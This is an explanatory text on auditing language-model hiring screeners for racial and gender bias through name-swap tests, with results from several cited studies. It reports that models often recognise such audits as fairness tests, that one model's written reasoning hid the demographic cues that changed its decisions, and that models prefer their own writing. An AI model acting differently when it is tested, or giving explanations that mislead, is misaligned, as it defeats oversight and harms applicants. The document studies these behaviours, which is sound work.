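Audit studies can separate the effect of an applicant's group from the effect of everything else on the résumé, which selection rates from real applications can't do. The method works on screening software as well as on human employers. A tester submits a résumé, changes only the name or another sign of group membership, submits it again and compares the results. Both versions deserve the same decision, so the tester doesn't need to know what that decision is and doesn't need recorded labels.

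Most recent tests of this kind examine large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An employer can tell one in ordinary words to rate applicants or choose whom to interview.

### Two versions of the same application

A human employer in an audit study sees only one version of each application, but a program can assess both versions separately, with no memory of the first. The tester therefore observes both Y(1) and Y(0), whereas Sariola and colleagues had to predict one of them with their virtual twins.

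Suppose a program answers yes or no to n pairs of résumés, each with one white and one Black name. If b pairs get a yes only with the white name and c pairs only with the Black name,

racial gap in callbacks = (b − c) / n.

The sum b + c also matters because it counts the pairs in which the decision changed with the name. If 50 of 1,000 pairs get a yes only with the white name and another 50 only with the Black name, the gap is zero even though 100 decisions changed. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and so can answer the same question differently. Testers therefore reduce this randomness or submit each version more than once.

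### How human bias can reach a language model

The classifiers in earlier sections learned from one employer's decisions. Developers instead train a language model to predict text from a very large general collection, then adjust its behaviour in a stage called post-training. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, a 2024 preprint by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, points out that such a model can rate applicants without having been trained on any recruiter's ratings, so it need not learn from an employer's biased labels.

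Human bias can still enter a language model in other ways. The text it is first trained on contains stereotypes about who does which job. Post-training often relies on people's judgements of the model's answers. Developers also use post-training to discourage discrimination, which may overcorrect. An employer can also reintroduce ordinary label bias by showing the model examples of past hires or training it further on old decisions.

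### From conflicting early results to small gaps

Studies from 2024 disagreed about whom the models favoured. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) describes a study in which three models ranked real résumés under different names. HR Dive reported that the models favoured names associated with white people 85% of the time and names associated with women 11% of the time. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found seven of ten models biased against men in at least one industry. A later experiment, summarised in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, found that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

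These studies used different models, résumés and tasks, so the disagreement is hard to explain. Later results have been more consistent, though not uniform.

*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. The researchers made eight versions of each of 801 applications, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and other details. Each of the 11 models in the final study received the résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview, then gave a hiring score from 1 to 5.

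The models tended to rate women slightly above men and minority applicants slightly above white ones. The paper's *Supplemental Material* reports that the resulting differences in hiring rates were a few percentage points, and were largest at the highest cut-offs. To check whether one model, GPT-3.5, was responding to the district's diversity, the researchers replaced the district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia, and the pattern remained.

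Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested more models on a wider range of jobs. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, which gave 24,024 pairs with one white and one Black name. Each of 14 models decided whether to call each candidate. These are five of the results:

| Model and release year | Callback rate | Racial gap, in points | Pairs in which the decision differed |
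|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | 91% | 2.1 in favour of white names | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 42% | 3.0 in favour of Black names | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 2025 | 44% | 1.0 in favour of Black names | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 2026 | 78% | No clear gap | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1, 2026 | 65% | 1.6 in favour of Black names | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap in favour of white names is about the same size as the one Kline, Rose and Walters found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, seven favoured Black names by a margin that remained significant after a correction for the number of models, two did so less clearly, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

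Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias, and Gaebler and colleagues suspect something similar. This is plausible, but neither study compared a model before and after post-training. The claim that the bias reversed over time also depends on a single model from 2023. The paper doesn't explain why GPT-oss-120b called back 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the instructions were the same.

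In other tests, models also favored women. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used Japanese résumés, a female name raised the average score from five models by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the effect was significant in four of them. Across the models in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), women were about 14% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men.

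Callback rates make these gaps hard to compare. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and a name lowers every applicant's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. The table shows the effect on callback rates at four cut-offs.

| Pass with the favoured name | Pass with the other name | Gap, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 89.3% | 1.7 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 46.0% | 4.0 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 1.6 | 0.84 |
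| 2% | 1.6% | 0.4 | 0.78 |

The penalty is the same in every row, but its effect looks negligible when nearly everyone passes and would fail the four-fifths rule when only 2% do. A test in which a model approves most candidates may therefore show little about how the model would treat applicants when hundreds compete for one job.

### When details of the job change the result

Real employers give a model more than a résumé and a short instruction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the added information matters. They started with a simple test, in which they gave the models about 110 real résumés from information technology and told them not to discriminate. The gaps between demographic groups were close to zero.

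The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, selected Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap for Mistral Small, whose weights are publicly available, grew from 2 points to 11. These figures are averages over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate. The largest average was 12 points, and the gap reached 15 with some individual versions. Whenever the added details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

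Meta's description included phrases about diversity that might have explained the gaps, but the gaps stayed about as large after the researchers deleted those phrases. Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An employer who read the explanations would have found ordinary remarks about skills and experience.

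Karvonen and Marks also changed the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared the average lists for texts about Black and white people, and for texts about men and women, to find the directions in which the averages differed. During screening, they moved each résumé's position along those directions to the midpoint between the two groups. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point, although one model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points. Employers can't use this method with most commercial products because it requires access to the model's internals.

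The wording of a job advertisement can matter too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models rated candidates against advertisements that used either "agentic" language, which stresses independence and ambition, for example, or "communal" language, which stresses cooperation. Women scored 6.7 out of 10 on average with the agentic version and 7.5 with the communal one. Men's scores did not change significantly. An employer who tests a model with only one advertisement could therefore miss a problem that appears when the wording changes.

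### When the model can tell it is a test

Employers in an audit study don't know they are taking part, but a language model that receives four identical résumés under different names has a strong clue that it is being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave sets of résumés like this to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When asked in a separate session what the request had been for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They ranked all four candidates equal in every case.

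The ties may reflect the résumés' identical content rather than a hidden racial preference, since the models also gave equal ranks whenever the résumés differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the four candidates résumés of different quality and balanced quality across racial groups over many lists. The models then described the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time.

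Vohra and Ravikiran sent language models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, résumés with Black names scored 0.05 points higher than those with white names on a five-point scale, and callback rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points. These results seem more reassuring than those of Gao and colleagues, but the two studies shared only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, and used different résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran also used short instructions without a company description, so their results don't show how current models would respond to the details that Karvonen and Marks added.

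As one check, the researchers reworded the instructions, and the racial gap seemed to reverse. They then found that the Black and white names in that part of the test had been on different applications. When they compared the names on the same applications, the apparent effect shrank from −0.32 points to −0.01.

### An average gap of zero

In the tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini had almost no average racial gap, but it chose only the résumé with the white name in 871 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 904. The study doesn't show how often its decisions would have differed between two white names, so race may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a rejected applicant might have been called back under a different name.

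In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of instability in summaries, which a recruiter or another program might read instead of the full résumé. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of 1,073 invented résumés under names from eight groups. The researchers ran each version twice to compare the effect of changing the name with the effect of rerunning the model.

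The factual sentences in the summaries stayed largely the same when the applicant's name changed. The sentence assessing the applicant's fit for the job varied a little more, mainly in a few extreme cases. When another language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, these differences changed some outcomes but did not consistently help or hurt any group, so an audit that reported only average gaps could miss them.

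### What a name swap leaves open

A name "rarely points to one clean attribute" (*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, 2026). Besides race and gender, it may suggest a person's social class or, because first names go in and out of fashion, their age. A model that gives a distinctively Black name a lower score may therefore be responding partly to class. Gaebler and colleagues checked some of this by asking the models to guess each applicant's race and gender. The guesses usually matched what the researchers had intended, and the effects of particular names were small. These results support using the names to signal race and gender, but they don't separate race from class.

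A name swap also measures only direct use of the name. Let s(r, a) be the score for a résumé r with a name from group a. The difference between the groups' average scores is the sum of two parts:

- the average of s(r, A) − s(r, B) over group B's résumés, which a name swap measures;
- the average of s(r, A) over group A's résumés minus its average over group B's, which it does not.

The part of a disparity between groups that a name-change test misses may come from real qualifications or from proxies. In the earlier example with hobbies, the classifier rejected most of group B's middling applicants and few of group A's, but a tester who changed the names would find no effect.

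Résumés give language models many such clues. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious signs of race and gender from the real applications, but a simple model could still predict both well. Removing these signs also made little difference to GPT-3.5's impact ratios. Karvonen and Marks removed names but added membership of a college's alumni network, and models favoured candidates linked to Georgetown or Emory less than those linked to two historically Black institutions. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) reports that recent models had become less biased by gender and race but were still significantly biased by educational background.

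In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) trained a classifier on census records to predict high incomes, as a stand-in for a hiring tool, then altered each person's sex, race and age group and flagged the decisions that changed. Correcting every flagged decision raised women's impact ratio only from 0.08 to 0.45. The remaining gap came through features such as education and working hours. The method's reported accuracy at finding biased decisions is weak evidence that it works, because Barach used the same test to define a biased decision. The data concern incomes, not job applications, so the figures are a rough illustration and don't carry over to hiring software.

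The test résumés are usually a convenience sample as well. Vohra and Ravikiran made thousands of hiring requests with only 12 invented profiles, Karvonen and Marks used résumés from one industry, and Gaebler and colleagues used résumés from one school district. Making more requests with the same résumés doesn't make them more like those of an employer's applicants. The main experiments in these studies also focus on race and gender. Age is harder to test, as it is with human employers, because a realistic résumé for an older applicant must also show a longer career.

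Equal scores for two versions of a résumé don't show that the scores predict good work. A program that scored applicants at random would have no average gap between names. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place on average, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured on the rankings. A tester who swapped names in a fixed order would never notice this effect of position. To check whether the scores predict good work, an employer needs a measure of good work, and performance ratings can have their own label bias.

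### Résumés written by the model that reads them

Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés, which creates a difference between applicants unrelated to their qualifications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They had several models write a new opening summary from the rest of each résumé. Each model then received only its own summary and the original, and chose the stronger.

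After the researchers controlled for length, style and similar features, the larger models chose their own summary 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the human one. A gap of 82 points means that a model chose its own summary in 91% of pairs and the human one in 9%. In simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, applicants who used the screening model to write their summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

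The machine-written summaries may have been better in ways the controls missed, so Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to compare some of the pairs. The three models tested this way chose their own version even when the human judges preferred the original. It is less certain that each model favours its own writing in particular, because part of the effect could be a general preference for machine-written text. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more than half the time, and preferences between different models' summaries were generally weaker and less consistent.

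Telling the models to ignore who had written the text reduced GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 61 and Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30. A majority vote with two much smaller models reduced the gaps to between 23 and 30 points. The smaller models showed little self-preference, but they may be worse at recognising a good summary, so an employer should check how the vote affects the quality of the shortlist.

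Self-preference mostly cancels out in a name swap, because both versions of the résumé contain the same text. It can still hide a gap between groups by lifting nearly every résumé above the cut-off. It can also create a false gap if a tester has too few real applications from one group and asks the screening model to write more.

Among real applicants, the effect could differ between groups. Suppose that 60% of group A and 30% of group B use the screening model to write their summaries, and that doing so raises their chance of being shortlisted from 25% to 40%. If the groups are otherwise identical, the model shortlists 34% of group A and 29.5% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.87. A test that changes only the names on résumés would not detect this gap, because it comes from how the summaries are written.
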